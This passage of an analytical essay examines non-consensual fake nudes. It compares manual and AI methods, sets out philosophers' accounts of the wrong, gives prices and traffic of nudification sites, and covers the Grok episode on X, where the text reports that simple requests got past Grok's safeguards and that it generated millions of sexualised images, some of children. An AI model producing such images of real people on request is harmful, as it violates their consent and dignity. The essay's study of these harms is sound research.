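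American privacy law offers a precedent for treating low cost as important in itself. *United States v. Jones* (2012) concerned police who had used a GPS device to track a suspect's car. Police had always been free to follow a car, but Justice Alito wrote, in a passage quoted on the blog TeachPrivacy, that people expected the authorities would not, and mostly "simply could not", secretly record a car's every movement for a very long period. According to the blog, five justices held this view. The parallel is imperfect, because following a car for an afternoon is lawful, whereas a single fake nude already wrongs someone. *Jones* supports the idea that new legal protection may be needed when an intrusion that used to be difficult becomes easy, but it gives no reason to think that nudification mattered less when it was rare.

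Ajder proposes restoring some of the difficulty. He told Angler that the key was "creating friction", with app stores and other platforms removing malicious tools and internet providers perhaps blocking them. He did not want to ban every technology that could produce a deepfake, and he accepted that determined users would still find a way. Bans on dedicated tools follow the same reasoning. Friction should work best on the many people who try an app once out of curiosity. A few persistent users make a large share of the images, so friction may reduce the number of makers more than the number of images. Cuevas and Ribeiro (2026), in *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks*, found no drop in output on three other sites after a new American law and the closure of MrDeepFakes. People who post on such sites are likely to be among the most committed users and so the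 hardest to deter.

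## The view that the wrong is the missing consent, whatever the tool

Many researchers who study sexual abuse think that making a fake nude of someone without their consent is itself a wrong, whether the maker used scissors, Photoshop or an app, and however many other fakes exist. The legal scholars Clare McGlynn and Erika Rackley, the Australian researcher Nicola Henry and others place manual fakes, AI fakes and stolen real photographs on one continuum of image-based sexual abuse.

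McGlynn and Rackley, in *Image-Based Sexual Abuse*, define such abuse to include making a sexual image without consent, even if nobody distributes it. They object to the label "revenge porn" partly because it has led some governments to think that an image must be obscene, or that the perpetrator must want sexual gratification, before the law can act.

This view is older than the AI tools. McGlynn, Rackley and Houghton published *Beyond ‘Revenge Porn’* in March 2017, months before the first deepfakes. They describe revenge porn as part of a continuum of gendered, sexualised abuses with common characteristics, an idea based on Liz Kelly's 1988 book *Surviving Sexual Violence*. Dunn cites their article on sexual images made with photo-editing software.

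A large study by Henry and colleagues, summarised by Dunn, provides some evidence for treating altered and real intimate images alike. People whose pictures someone had altered described much the same harms as people whose real intimate images had been shared, though the first group was small. A minority of participants felt neutral about what had happened to them, or even found it funny or flattering. On the consent view, the maker still wronged them by not asking for their consent, whereas they would have little to complain about if harm were the only wrong.

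On the consent view, every earlier manual fake made without consent was a full wrong, and would have been even if there had been only one. People who think that cost and speed change the problem care most about how many more images are made with the apps. Those who see an old wrong done with a new tool agree with the consent view that the tool is irrelevant, but they tend to find the injury in publication. If Diane Rwigara's account of the Rwandan pictures is right, then on the consent view whoever made them wronged her by doing so, and would have wronged her even if they had deleted the pictures the same evening.

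McGlynn therefore wants creating the material without consent to be an offence. In Durham University's *Deepfake porn* (2024), she objects to laws that cover only distribution, because making the material without consent "is itself a violation". In *The ‘new voyeurism’*, McGlynn and Toparlak (2025) compare creating such material to spying on someone undressing. In an earlier legal opinion, they point out that voyeurs once used their own eyes and later phones and hidden cameras, and that most jurisdictions punish them whether or not they share anything.

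The comparison between faked nudes and voyeurism is imperfect because a voyeur sees the victim's real body, while a faked nude shows an invented one. The comparison holds only if voyeurism is wrong because the voyeur views someone sexually without consent, not because of what the voyeur learns.

Lara Karaian, a criminologist at Carleton University in Canada, objects to conflating these fakes with misogyny and sexual harm. In FIPA's *Addressing deepfake porn doesn’t require new criminal laws*, she likens them to Photoshopped "porno collages" that let people explore fantasies they will probably never fulfil. She cites the clinical psychologist David Ley, who thinks that loss, shame, hope and fantasy drive more of these cases than misogyny and anger do. Karaian agrees with the consent view that manual and AI fakes are alike, but draws the opposite conclusion. Ley's impression comes from clinical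 practice, and men who talk to a psychologist about their fakes may not be typical. Even if he is right, a man who fakes a nude of a former girlfriend because he misses her does so without her consent.

### The pervert's dilemma

It is harder to say whether an image that nobody else sees can wrong the person in it. In 2020 the philosopher Carl Öhman imagined that one person, A, posts videos of herself publicly, and another, B, uses AI to turn them into pornography, knowing that A would disapprove. In Öhman's case, A can never find out and nobody can ever pass the fake on. *Deepfakes at face value* (Kirkpatrick, 2026) uses the same case because these conditions rule out any damage to A's feelings, reputation or career, leaving only the making of the fake as a possible wrong.

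Öhman considered three claims, each of which seems plausible:

1. Making a pornographic deepfake of someone without their consent is wrong.
2. Having a private sexual fantasy about someone without their consent is normally permissible.
3. Under the two conditions, there is no morally relevant difference between the fake and the fantasy.

The three claims cannot all be true, a conflict Öhman called the pervert's dilemma. Anyone who accepts the second and third has to permit private fakes, and anyone who accepts the first and third has to condemn ordinary fantasies.

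The obvious response is to look for a moral difference between the fake and the fantasy. Making a fake takes work, which might show worse intent. Öhman replied that a fantasy does not become wrong because someone works hard on it, and that people would still object to a fake made with one click. If effort did matter, a manual faker would be more blameworthy than an app user who made the same picture. A fake also exists outside the maker's head, but Öhman could not see why that should matter in itself if nobody can find or share the fake.

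McGlynn and Toparlak answer the fantasy defence by pointing out that a digital file can be leaked deliberately, by accident or through hacking. This does not solve Öhman's puzzle, because he has ruled out leaks, but it is a good reply to nearly everyone who would use the defence in practice. The defence is weakest for online nudification apps, the most popular tools, because their users have already sent the photograph to the operator. Someone who uses scissors and glue or runs a model at home can come much closer to Öhman's conditions.

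Dunn says that a fake brings a fantasy into the real world, which changes the balance of rights between the person fantasizing and the person depicted. But a pencil drawing does too, and many people who condemn the fake would hesitate to condemn the drawing.

A good answer should therefore cover three cases. Suppose a man has an ordinary photograph of a colleague. He could make a nude image of her by drawing it in pencil, editing the photograph by hand, or running the photograph through an AI model on his own computer. In each case he shows the picture to nobody and later destroys it.

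### Öhman's answer: judge the practice

Öhman argued that whether deepfake pornography is wrong depends on how much of its context one considers. He borrowed this method from the philosopher Luciano Floridi, who pointed out that a hospital converted into a school is the same building to someone looking for the address, but not to someone who needs a doctor. Öhman argued that a private fake, considered alone, is no worse than a fantasy. As a practice, however, mostly men make and watch deepfake pornography of women who have not agreed to it, which arguably helps reduce women to sexual objects. He thought sexual fantasy was not gendered in this way, though he admitted that few researchers had measured this. He concluded that the practice is impermissible, although Dunn lists him among those who would permit the images.

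One of his examples shows how context can make an act wrong even when everyone directly involved has consented. A fraternity at a university in the American South paid Black students well to pose as slaves at its annual ball. The students took part willingly, but most people on campus still thought the event showed a serious failure to treat slavery with the right attitude.

Öhman himself considered a man who draws realistic pornographic pictures of women he has seen during the day and then destroys them. As far as Öhman knew, men did not commonly use such drawings to oppress women, so he saw no similar objection to them, though there could be one in another society. He did not discuss manual fakes, but by his reasoning South Korea's "acquaintance insulting" would probably count as a wrongful practice, while a lone faker with a darkroom in 1900 might have done nothing worse than fantasise.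 The same picture could become wrong because other men had started making similar ones. This puts Öhman closer to people who worry about scale than to those who think a single fake is wrong.

Öhman's explanation, which rests on gender inequality, has two serious problems. First, Kirkpatrick asks what happens if the person depicted is a rich, white, heterosexual Western man, and suspects that most people would still think the faker had wronged him. If so, gender inequality may make many fakes worse but cannot be the whole explanation. Second, Öhman accepted that the practice would be just as harmful if any one video had never been made, as a heap of sand is still a heap after someone removes a grain. This gives society a reason to object to the practice, but it does not show what complaint the colleague in the photograph could make against the man who used it.

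Rini and Cohen's *Deepfakes, Deep Harms* (2022) comes closer to explaining this with the idea of "virtual domination", which Kirkpatrick describes as sexual objectification aimed at specific women.

### Benn's answer: the picture is of her

In *Deepfakes, Pornography and Consent*, the philosopher Claire Benn (2025) looks for a complaint that the person depicted, in particular, can make and that does not depend on research into whether pornography causes harm. She begins with real photographs. Making a sexual image needs its own consent, because consenting to sex is different from consenting to a recording of it. For example, a hidden camera in a holiday flat wrongs a couple even though they both wanted to have sex.

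Benn then asks whether this also applies when the sexual part is invented. Privacy cannot explain the wrong, because the original photograph may be public and nobody has intruded on anything real. Defamation cannot explain it either, because it requires damage to someone's reputation, and a fake may show nothing that deserves disapproval. She answers that a picture can be "of us" in two ways, by looking like us or by having a material connection to us because light from our body produced it. A blurred photograph taken from the neck down is still a photograph of someone, even if she cannot recognise herself.

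Editing does not break this connection. Victorian portrait studios routinely removed wrinkles and slimmed waists. Today a phone can apply a filter before it takes the picture, so there may be no unedited original. Benn concludes that photographs and doctored images cannot be separated sharply enough for consent to matter for only one of them. She accepts that the connection can become too weak, for example if someone takes a single pixel of skin colour from a photograph, but she does not say exactly when that happens.

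The argument's last step is that an innocent photograph can come to require sexual consent. Benn's example is a nude photograph of Marilyn Monroe that was not pornography in *Life* magazine but would have been in *Hustler*. If a new setting can turn a picture into pornography, so can adding sexual content, and anyone who adds it needs the consent of the person pictured.

On this account, the private manual fake and the private AI fake are equally wrong. The drawing is a harder case because, if the man draws his colleague from memory, the picture looks like her but has no material connection to her. Benn suggests that intending to depict a particular person might be enough to make the drawing wrong, but leaves the question open.

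Benn's account also covers the performer whose body appears in a manual composite, whom the others mostly overlook. Her reasoning implies that the faker needs the performer's consent as well, even if nobody can recognise her. For AI fakes, Benn notes that if the connection between a photograph and the fake made from it never breaks, everyone whose photographs helped train the model might have a complaint. That seems too many people, which is a good reason to think the connection does break somewhere.

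A critic could object that the photographer also helped cause the picture, yet nobody would call it a picture of the photographer. Benn's argument relies on what the photograph captures, not on purely causal links like this one. A critic could also object that people agree to let websites use their pictures when they accept the terms of service. Benn replies that clicking "accept" is a poor form of consent to anything, and that nobody can give blanket consent to sexual images.

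### Kirkpatrick's answer: a wrong without harm

Kirkpatrick compares making a private fake to a trespass that does no damage. A stranger who walks through an empty house and leaves no trace still wrongs the owner, because the owner has the right to decide who comes in. Kirkpatrick thinks people have a similar interest in deciding who may use their image and how.

Kirkpatrick separates this interest from worries about lies or leaked secrets by imagining a porn actor who has already released a scene. A faker films a body double copying it frame by frame, then uses AI to add the actor's face. The result shows nothing false or private, but Kirkpatrick thinks the faker has still wronged the actor. Similarly, a man who is owed £50 commits a wrong if he steals the debtor's chequebook and forges a cheque for exactly £50, because the cheque was not his to write.

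A right to control every use of one's image would be absurd, because it would stop people from showing a hairdresser a stranger's photograph or drawing a cartoon of a politician. Kirkpatrick therefore distinguishes depiction from simulation. A painter interprets the subject through the painter's own skill, while an AI model uses the subject's face as raw material for a new performance. By this distinction, a pencil drawing is permissible but a private AI fake is wrong.

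Kirkpatrick does not deal directly with the manual fake, which resembles both a painting and an app's output. A Photoshop user relies on personal skill, as a painter does, but also puts the colleague's actual face into the picture, as an app does. If skill excuses the painter, it should partly excuse a talented faker, and then the tool would make a moral difference. That is hard to believe, since the faker's skill gives the colleague no reason to mind less. Under Kirkpatrick's wider principle, which also covers upskirting and "revenge porn", the manual fake could be wrong regardless of whether an algorithm was involved. The moral distinction would then be between using someone's photograph and merely portraying them, which is close to Benn's position.

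### A less severe verdict

The philosophers Daniel Story and Ryan Jenkins think that sharing a sexual deepfake without consent is inherently wrong, but doubt that making one privately is. As Kirkpatrick explains, they base the wrong on a right not to have others tamper with one's social identity, which matters because people want some control over their relationships. A picture that nobody else sees doesn't change the social identity of the person shown among other people. The maker might start to treat that person differently, which is partly why Story and Jenkins find private making worrisome, but a fantasy could have the same effect.

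By this reasoning, all three pictures are alike while they stay private. They differ only if other people see them, because viewers find a realistic image harder to doubt than a drawing. A convincing manual fake would then be as bad as a convincing AI fake.

The verdicts compare as follows. Some of those on drawings and manual fakes are inferences, because several of these philosophers wrote mainly about AI.

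| Account | Private drawing | Private manual fake | Private AI fake |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Öhman | Permissible, unless such drawings become a means of oppression | Depends on the part manual fakes play in society | Like a fantasy in isolation, but part of a wrongful practice |
| Benn | Unsettled | Wrong | Wrong |
| Kirkpatrick | Permissible | Unclear, but probably wrong | Wrong |
| Story and Jenkins | Probably not wrong in itself | Probably not wrong in itself | Probably not wrong in itself |

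These verdicts rest on a disagreement about whether an act can wrong someone if it changes nothing in her life. The trespass example suggests that it can. But Kirkpatrick accepts that some people will still see the private fake as a fantasy made with better tools, and calls this a stalemate of intuitions. Benn's argument handles the comparison with manual editing best, since it explains why the two fakes are equally wrong and why a drawing might differ. But a material connection to a photograph seems a rather weak reason for so strong a claim when nobody will ever see the result.

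### Why sexual images in particular

Räsänen (2026), in *OnlyFans and Deep Fake Porn*, argues that missing consent cannot fully explain the wrong. He imagines two fake videos of Italy's prime minister, Giorgia Meloni, both made and shared without her consent. One shows her eating an apple and the other is pornographic. Almost everyone thinks the pornographic one is much worse, so he concludes that the extra wrong must come from the sexual content. But if sex is special in this way, he argues, it becomes difficult to accept people selling sexual videos of themselves on the subscription site OnlyFans, because they treat sex as ordinary work. His aim is to show that people who accept sex work and condemn deepfake porn are inconsistent, not to condemn the first or defend the second.

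Räsänen is right that missing consent does not fully explain the wrong. McGlynn and Rackley's definition already adds a further condition, since it covers only sexual images. His charge of inconsistency is less convincing, because it assumes that sex can be special only if it has to be private or loving. Taking someone's kidney without permission is far worse than taking their coat, but this does not make it wrong to donate one. A person's own decision may likewise carry unusual weight in sexual matters, and a woman who chooses to sell videos of herself has made that decision. Räsänen would still ask why sexual decisions carry more weight than other decisions about the body, and consent theorists need a better answer than they have given so far.

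### What the public thinks

Öhman assumed that most people would condemn fakes made for private use but admitted that he had no data. Later surveys suggest that people object to making the images, and more strongly to sharing them. Dunn reports that when Rebecca Umbach, Nicola Henry and colleagues surveyed more than 16,000 people in ten countries, most considered it harmful to create and distribute deepfakes without consent. In two British studies that Dunn also summarises, participants judged sexual deepfakes more harmful when they were shared than when the maker kept them private. Participants also judged deepfakes more harmful if they showed a woman or someone the participant knew.

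The difference between private use and sharing is consistent with the consent view. Benn holds that distribution needs its own consent, so someone who makes a fake and then posts it, both without consent, commits two wrongs.

Participants' greater concern about images of women fits Öhman's emphasis on gender and is harder to explain if only consent matters. But they may have expected women to suffer more from such images.

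Participants in an American study by Kugler and Pace considered it highly blameworthy to distribute a sexual deepfake even when it was clearly labelled as fake. This suggests that deception is not people's main objection, and that they would also condemn an obvious Photoshop composite.

This is weak evidence about Öhman's imaginary case, because respondents asked about private use may still think of a file on a phone that somebody could find. To test the intuition, researchers would have to persuade people that the image could never get out, then ask whether the man had still wronged his colleague.

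## How far the price, skill and time have fallen

If a fake is wrong because the person shown didn't consent, it is as wrong at $500 as at 30 cents. But the argument that low cost and speed have changed the problem depends on a large fall in cost. The fall has been very large for people without editing skills and much smaller for people who have them. The evidence on present prices is fairly good, but evidence from the Photoshop years is thin because nobody seems to have systematically recorded what manual fakers charged or how long they took.

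### What people paid for a fake made to order

The best price data come from the now-closed MrDeepFakes marketplace, where customers posted requests on a forum and makers replied. For *Characterizing the MrDeepFakes Sexual Deepfake Marketplace*, Han, Li and colleagues (2024) collected its public posts in October and November 2023. They found 830 paid requests, but most buyers and sellers settled the price in private, so only 58 posts named a sum that a buyer would pay or a seller would accept. These prices averaged $87.50, and about one in eight was $200 or more.

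The lowest price was $1 for a one-minute video within half an hour, from a seller who excluded one kind of scene that face-swap software handles badly. A moderator who also sold fakes, and so had an interest in saying this, warned buyers that nobody could deliver quality for $10 to $50. Other makers on the forum agreed. One buyer reported receiving a requested video of their own partner within a week.

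These prices are weak evidence about the manual era, because they are for videos and the makers mostly used AI. The exception is the highest price, $1,500, but that was a moderator's guess about one unusually difficult video, and nobody reported paying it. The buyer wanted a film scene that the moderator thought was too complicated for AI, so the moderator suggested hiring a film-effects professional for $500 to $1,500 and allowing at least two weeks.

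Another senior forum member wrote that AI might have "killed" manual faking. This person thought it had let people with less time or skill sell fakes and had made it harder to earn money from them. If so, prices probably fell, but Han and colleagues could not tell from the public posts.

No comparable survey exists for manually edited still pictures. Many hobbyists probably charged nothing, but people who ask strangers for free fakes often wait a long time or get none. On MrDeepFakes, the median wait for a first reply was 16 hours for paid requests and five days for unpaid ones. Medeiros, Jadhav and colleagues (2026), in *It Takes a Forum*, counted 17,702 requests for fakes on one 4chan board between June and November 2025 and found that only 62 had succeeded. Their software analysed only text and missed some replies, which may partly explain why their success rate is so far below the 22.6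 percent Cui and colleagues found by matching faces.

The closest figure to a market price for a single commissioned image is the $20 that one website charged in 2024, with explicit poses priced higher. The site presents itself as a nudification tool but passes each photograph to a human "expert", who edits it with AI software.

Buyers can also commission AI-made sexual content on mainstream marketplaces such as the freelance site Fiverr, where *From Underground to Mainstream Marketplaces* identified 593 listings. About three-quarters of the sellers had joined in 2025. Some listings may involve invented characters or people who have consented, so the total may include services that are not abusive.

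### What the sites charge now

Gibson, Olszewski and colleagues (2025) report the full results of their twenty-site study in *Analyzing the AI Nudification Application Ecosystem*. They took the sites' names from campaign groups and from online articles that rank such tools, and visited the sites, including the one with the human expert, in July 2024. They went through each site as a customer would, from the home page to closing an account, and noted its features and prices. For ethical reasons, they did not upload any photographs.

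On the 19 sites that relied on software alone, an image cost an average of 31 cents on the cheapest paid plan, with a range of 6 cents to $1. A magazine article by four of the same researchers gives the average as 64 cents and does not explain the difference. It compares that with the $87.50 from MrDeepFakes and concludes that the price has fallen by two orders of magnitude. The arithmetic is right, but the 64 cents is for a still image and the $87.50 is for a custom video. The human expert's $20 is a fairer comparison, at about 65 times the 31-cent average, but it comes from a single seller, who also used AI.

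Kaylee Williams, a doctoral student at Columbia Journalism School, studied 29 nudification apps and found that 26 had a free trial or a free tier, according to *New Study Examines Features and Policies for 29 AI ‘Undressing’ Apps* (Bernard, 2025). Six sold single images or small bundles, which suit someone who wants only one picture. Williams started with 101 candidates and removed those that were defunct, duplicated, in Russian or mainly for something else. For legal and ethical reasons, Williams also removed apps that did not require users and subjects to be adults, so the sample probably omits some of the least scrupulous operators.

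In March 2026, the Institute for Strategic Dialogue did the largest count of nudification sites. It searched Google, Bing, Yahoo and social media and found 181 websites where a user could upload a photograph of a real person and get a sexualised image or video. It checked each site by hand and examined 28 in detail, without making any images. Sites typically gave away one to five generations, then charged 10 to 50 cents each. Monthly subscriptions cost about $10 to $20.

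Eight of the sites in Gibson and colleagues' sample offered free nudification, but all eight blurred the result or covered it with a watermark large enough to make people pay. A user can therefore try the tool for free but may have to pay for a convincing picture.

The Institute for Strategic Dialogue writes that competition has driven prices down significantly, but its figures do not show much of a fall since 2024. The earlier average of 31 cents is in the middle of its 10-to-50-cent range. Most of the drop from $20 seems to have come when software replaced the person doing the work, and a further cut from 30 cents to 15 would matter much less to a customer.

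These are all prices per attempt. None of the three studies tested the output, so they don't show what a convincing image costs. If a user throws away four pictures for every one kept, each kept picture costs $1.55 rather than 31 cents.

### What happened to skill

Early face-swap software required expertise. In 2023, experienced members of the MrDeepFakes forum still advised beginners to buy a powerful graphics card and collect 3,000 to 15,000 pictures of a face to make a good video. Half of the discussion threads in the forum's sections on sexual deepfake videos were about technical problems, according to Han and colleagues. Newer programs needed as little as one picture but handled complicated scenes badly.

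Nudification websites chose the AI model and ran it on their own servers, so customers could use it by clicking a button. Someone using one of these websites in 2024 needed less skill than a hobbyist running the free software that experts preferred, even though both used AI. Comparing Photoshop with "AI" as a single category hides this difference in skill.

People who want more control than the websites allow still learn the harder methods. Medeiros and colleagues followed the 172 named 4chan users who posted fakes. Of these, 71 had first appeared on the board in some other role, usually chatting about the pictures. Before posting a fake of their own, 40 of the 71 had dealt with a more experienced user who taught others. The researchers could follow only users who chose a name, and over 95 percent of posts were anonymous. Even so, skill is still useful for making an elaborate fake, though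 a basic one no longer requires it.

### Thirty pictures of thirty classmates

A worked example makes the changes easier to compare. Suppose that a university student wants one fake nude of each of 30 classmates and already has a suitable photograph of every one. The student could pay someone, edit the pictures by hand or use a website. The calculation uses these assumptions:

- A commissioned picture costs $20, as on the site with the human expert. The student spends five minutes on each order, and the maker delivers one picture a day.
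- A beginner needs four hours of tutorials, roughly what DeepNude's creator claimed, and then an hour per picture. The editing software is free or already on the student's computer.
- A skilled editor needs ten minutes per picture, in line with the "several minutes" that Vice reported.
- The website charges 31 cents per picture. Finding it, registering and paying take ten minutes, and each picture then takes one minute to upload, generate and save. Gibson and colleagues report that some sites return an image in barely 15 seconds.
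- The student accepts every picture at the first attempt.

The one-hour, one-minute and one-a-day figures are guesses.

| Method | Money | Student's own time | Wait for the last picture |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Commission | $600 | 2.5 hours | 30 days |
| Manual editing, beginner | $0 | 34 hours | None beyond the work |
| Manual editing, already skilled | $0 | 5 hours | None beyond the work |
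| Nudification website | $9.30 | 40 minutes | None beyond the work |

The website saves the beginner more than 33 hours and the skilled editor a little over four hours, but it costs either of them about $9 more than doing the work by hand. The price has fallen only for people who would otherwise have paid someone to do it.

For a single picture, a skilled editor needs ten minutes, the website eleven, and a beginner five hours. The apps therefore changed almost nothing for the few people who could already make a good fake and wanted only one, as the old-wrong view would predict. They changed a great deal for everyone else, including skilled editors who wanted many pictures.

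These results depend partly on guesses. If the beginner needs 40 hours of practice, the total rises from 34 hours to 70. If every picture from the website takes two attempts, the cost doubles to $18.60 and the time rises to 70 minutes. At the average price on MrDeepFakes, the commission would cost $2,625, though the student would get 30 videos. The website remains much faster than a beginner in all of these cases. The comparison with the skilled editor is the weakest, because the editor's advantage disappears or grows depending on how much correction the AI pictures need.

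### How customers find the sites

The Institute for Strategic Dialogue used estimates from SimilarWeb, a company that models web traffic, to study how people reached the ten most visited nudification sites. These sites received 161 million visits between December 2025 and February 2026.

| Route to the site | Share of visits |
| --- | --- |
| Direct | 52.5% |
| Unpaid search results | 25.0% |
| Links on other websites | 16.1% |
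| Social media | 3.6% |
| Display advertising | 2.7% |

People who visit a site directly have usually typed its address or used a bookmark, so many of these visitors probably knew the site already. Search engines also bring in people who do not know the site. A simple search on Google, Bing or Yahoo returned links to such tools on the first page, often through articles that ranked the "best" ones, including one on a website about crochet. When the Institute for Strategic Dialogue asked six AI chatbots for a list of nudification apps, all six refused, including Grok.

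Although the percentages in the table are small, display advertising accounted for 4.39 million visits in three months, and social media for 5.8 million, more than half of them from YouTube and X. Indicator found more than 25,000 advertisements for nudification tools on Facebook and Instagram during 2025, although Meta's rules prohibit them.

Users do some of the promotion. Eight of the twenty sites in Gibson and colleagues' study paid commissions to selected affiliates, and five gave any user two or three free generations for recruiting someone. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue reports that one operator told potential affiliates it had paid out more than $2.6 million in commissions of up to 40 percent of revenue. If that is true, affiliates brought in at least $6.5 million in sales, but the operator was trying to recruit people and may have exaggerated.

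On six Reddit forums for AI-generated sexual content, Medeiros and colleagues found 3,683 posts and comments that mentioned a commercial nudification app. Two-thirds of these contained a referral link, and only one mentioned consent. Most promoters posted for a day or two, often underneath someone else's popular link. One post about a Telegram bot drew more than 380 replies in which people shared their own referral links. Mentions of the most popular app fell sharply in October 2025 after its operator reserved the right to cancel rewards and remove credits, and many later mentions were complaints about lost credits. Many promoters seem to have been motivated more by the credits than by enthusiasm for the app.

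### App stores and what their downloads mean

Nudification apps are also available in the Apple and Google app stores, which are familiar to people who would hesitate to give payment details to an unknown website. In January 2026 the Tech Transparency Project, an American group that investigates technology companies, found 55 apps in Google's store and 47 in Apple's that could easily create sexualised images of women without their consent (Campaign for Accountability, *TTP Report*, 2026). It also noted that the apps appeared to break both companies' rules.

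For *Dangerous by Design*, the Tech Transparency Project tested whether Apple's and Google's app stores led people to nudification apps. Investigators searched each store for seven terms, including "nudify", "undress" and "face swap", and tried the first ten results for each, using pictures of women who did not exist. Of the 46 different apps that Apple's store returned, 18 could show a woman nude or scantily clad, as could 20 of the 49 from Google's. Three of the seven Apple searches put an advertisement for such an app at the top, and both stores' autocomplete suggested search terms that led to more of them. Across the whole investigation, 31 of the apps had age ratings that made them available to minors.

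The apps in this investigation had 483 million downloads and $122 million in revenue over their lifetimes, according to the analytics firm AppMagic. The download total includes people who did not set out to undress anyone, because many of the apps are face-swap programs, photo editors or chatbots that people install for ordinary reasons. Some would produce a bikini picture but refused nudity. If an app added the undressing feature later, its earlier downloads are still included, and someone who installs three of the apps is counted three times.

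Revenue was about 25 cents per download, so most people who installed the apps probably spent nothing on them. This is consistent with people trying a free novelty, but also with people making a few abusive pictures with the free features. The tests show what the apps can do and how easy they are to find. To learn how often people use them for abuse, researchers would need records of what users asked the apps to make.

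### How customers pay

Many sites display the logos of ordinary card and payment companies, which reassures customers. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue found that Square, Stripe and PayPal were each mentioned on between 20 and 39 of the 181 sites. It did not check whether these companies handled the payments, and it had no evidence that they knew about the sites.

Its closer study of 28 sites found that card payments can go through an intermediary. The customer enters card details on a page that looks like any other online shop's, then the intermediary takes the money and the nudification site receives cryptocurrency. Because the site never deals with the card company directly, the company has more trouble identifying it and cutting it off.

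Other sites ask for cryptocurrency openly. Of the twenty sites that Gibson and colleagues examined, seventeen accepted it, five accepted nothing else, and four gave a discount of 10 to 20 percent for using it. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue's automated scan found references to cryptocurrency on only 24 of 181 sites, but this is almost certainly an undercount because the scan could not detect payment systems that create a new address for each purchase.

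Some sites and many Telegram bots take Telegram Stars, a currency that users of the messaging app buy through Apple's or Google's payment systems. One website with more than a million estimated visitors a month also uses "dealers", who accept money into their personal accounts on ordinary payment apps and pass it on. The site advertised that dealers could earn $1,000 to $5,000 a month. Another business uses one company to collect the money and another to provide the service. It is registered in England and Belize, and its terms apply Estonian law.

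These arrangements restore a little of the effort that the software removed. A person who has never bought cryptocurrency may give up at the checkout, so a site has good reason to make the transaction look like a card payment.

### What visitor numbers can show

Together, the 181 sites averaged 40.1 million unique visitors a month between December 2025 and March 2026, and the busiest had more than 9 million. This traffic does not show that 40 million people made fake nudes each month.

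SimilarWeb counts unique visitors separately for each site, so someone who tries three sites in a month is counted three times. If the typical visitor used two, the 40.1 million would represent about 20 million people. Overlap is likely because the same operators often run several sites, which also means the 181 sites belong to fewer than 181 businesses. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue found signs of at least 12 groups of related domains among the 28 sites it examined closely, and one site's price page sent customers straight to another site.

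The number of visits also differs from the number of images made. One visitor may look at the prices and leave, while another makes 50 images in a sitting. If one in ten of the 40.1 million visitors made a single image, the total would be about 4 million images a month. If half of them made five each, it would be about 100 million. Both rates are invented, and the traffic data cannot show which is closer to the truth.

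Traffic estimates also depend on which sites are counted. Ten leading nudification sites that Indicator tracks had just over 10 million visits in October 2025, 4 percent more than six months earlier. The ten busiest sites in the Institute for Strategic Dialogue's list together averaged about 54 million visits a month that winter. Some of the difference may be real growth, especially as Grok was in the news in January. But the Institute's list also includes face-swap tools and general image editors with weak safeguards, and some of their visitors must have come for something else. Because the two totals differ fivefold, neither is a reliable measure of the size of the trade.

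In 2023 the research firm Graphika counted 24 million unique visitors to 34 providers in one month. The 2026 total is about two-thirds higher, but it covers more than five times as many sites, so it does not show that traffic rose by two-thirds.

Other gaps make the total too low. SimilarWeb had no data for 21 of the 181 sites, and the count leaves out app-store downloads, people who run a model on their own computers, and Telegram bots, of which the Institute for Strategic Dialogue found at least 36. The traffic figures are good evidence that the tools have a mass audience, though manual faking could do harm without one. They are poor evidence of how many images that audience makes. The operators' records could settle the question, since a business that sells credits has to count every image.

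## What happened when Grok edited photographs on request in public

Unlike the nudification sites, Grok's public account posted its pictures on X, where researchers could collect and count them. For about two weeks around New Year 2026, X users could get Grok to sexualise a stranger's photograph without paying or learning how to edit. This episode is the closest there has been to an experiment in removing both the expense and the skill needed to make a fake, although other things also changed.

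### How four steps became one

Fontana and colleagues at Delft University of Technology argue that Grok reduced the four steps of using a nudification app, from finding the tool to posting the fake, to one. Grok was part of a network that people already had open. The photograph was often in the post they were reading, and if not, they could attach one. They named Grok's account in a public reply, and Grok posted the edited picture in the same thread.

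The fake therefore tended to appear under the original photograph. *Grok Unleashed* (Bouchaud, 2026) analysed 50,000 posts that mentioned Grok between December 25 and January 1. About 95 percent were replies, and 97.5 percent of those were under somebody else's post. Perhaps only a quarter of the posts asked for a picture, so these figures include ordinary questions to Grok. But they show how easily a stranger could put a fake in front of the woman it depicted and her followers.

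Grok also had a private chat inside X and a separate website and app, where nobody else saw a picture unless the user shared a link. The main estimates of the episode leave out these private pictures.

### The surge

The four steps had merged long before the surge. According to the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Commissioner-initiated complaints concerning X Corp.’s and X.AI LLC’s compliance with PIPEDA* (2026), Grok's public account began generating images from written requests in March 2025 and editing existing pictures about a month later. In July a new model, Grok Imagine, made edited faces look more like the originals. On December 23 and 24, xAI added an "Edit Image" button to pictures on X, including other people's. The button sent users to Grok's website, where they could download the result or post it on X.

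People were asking Grok's public account to undress women before December 31, when Musk shared a picture that Grok had made of him in a bikini. *AI-generated Image Abuse* (2026), by AI Forensics, the research group that published Bouchaud's study, describes an escalation throughout December. In the nine days before Musk's post, Grok generated 311,762 images, according to Conger and colleagues at the New York Times. From December 31 to January 8 it generated more than 4.4 million, about 14 times as many.

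X and xAI told the Privacy Commissioner that "adversarial users" had got around the safeguards with innocent-looking words. But AI Forensics found that simple, direct requests worked.

### Why the estimates differ

Genevieve Oh, a deepfake researcher, analysed the Grok account's images for 24 hours on January 5 and 6 and counted about 6,700 an hour that were sexually suggestive or "nudifying". The other five leading websites for such pictures averaged 79 an hour, according to The Star's *Musk’s Grok AI generated thousands of undressed images per hour on X* (2026). Grok posted about 85 times as many as the five sites combined if 79 is their total, or about 17 times as many if 79 is the average for each site. The comparison presumably omits pictures that people made with nudification apps and kept private.

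The New York Times took its total of 4.4 million images from Tweet Binder, a company that collects posts on X. Conger and colleagues ran two AI models on 525,000 images from the first week of January, one to find images containing women and the other to classify those images as sexual or not. The newspaper checked a selection by hand. It conservatively estimated that 41 percent of the 4.4 million, or 1.8 million images in nine days, were sexualised images of women.

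The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a British non-profit, randomly sampled 20,000 of the 4.6 million images that Grok made in the 11 days from December 29. Using an AI tool, it classed 65 percent as sexualised, which implies about three million overall. Its definition, quoted in Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images*, includes any photorealistic picture of a person in "underwear, swimwear or similarly revealing clothing". The sample also contained 101 sexualised images of children, from which the Center estimated a total of about 23,000. With only 101 cases, chance alone could make that total about a fifth too high or too low.

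| Estimate | Period | What it counts | Share of Grok's images | Total or rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
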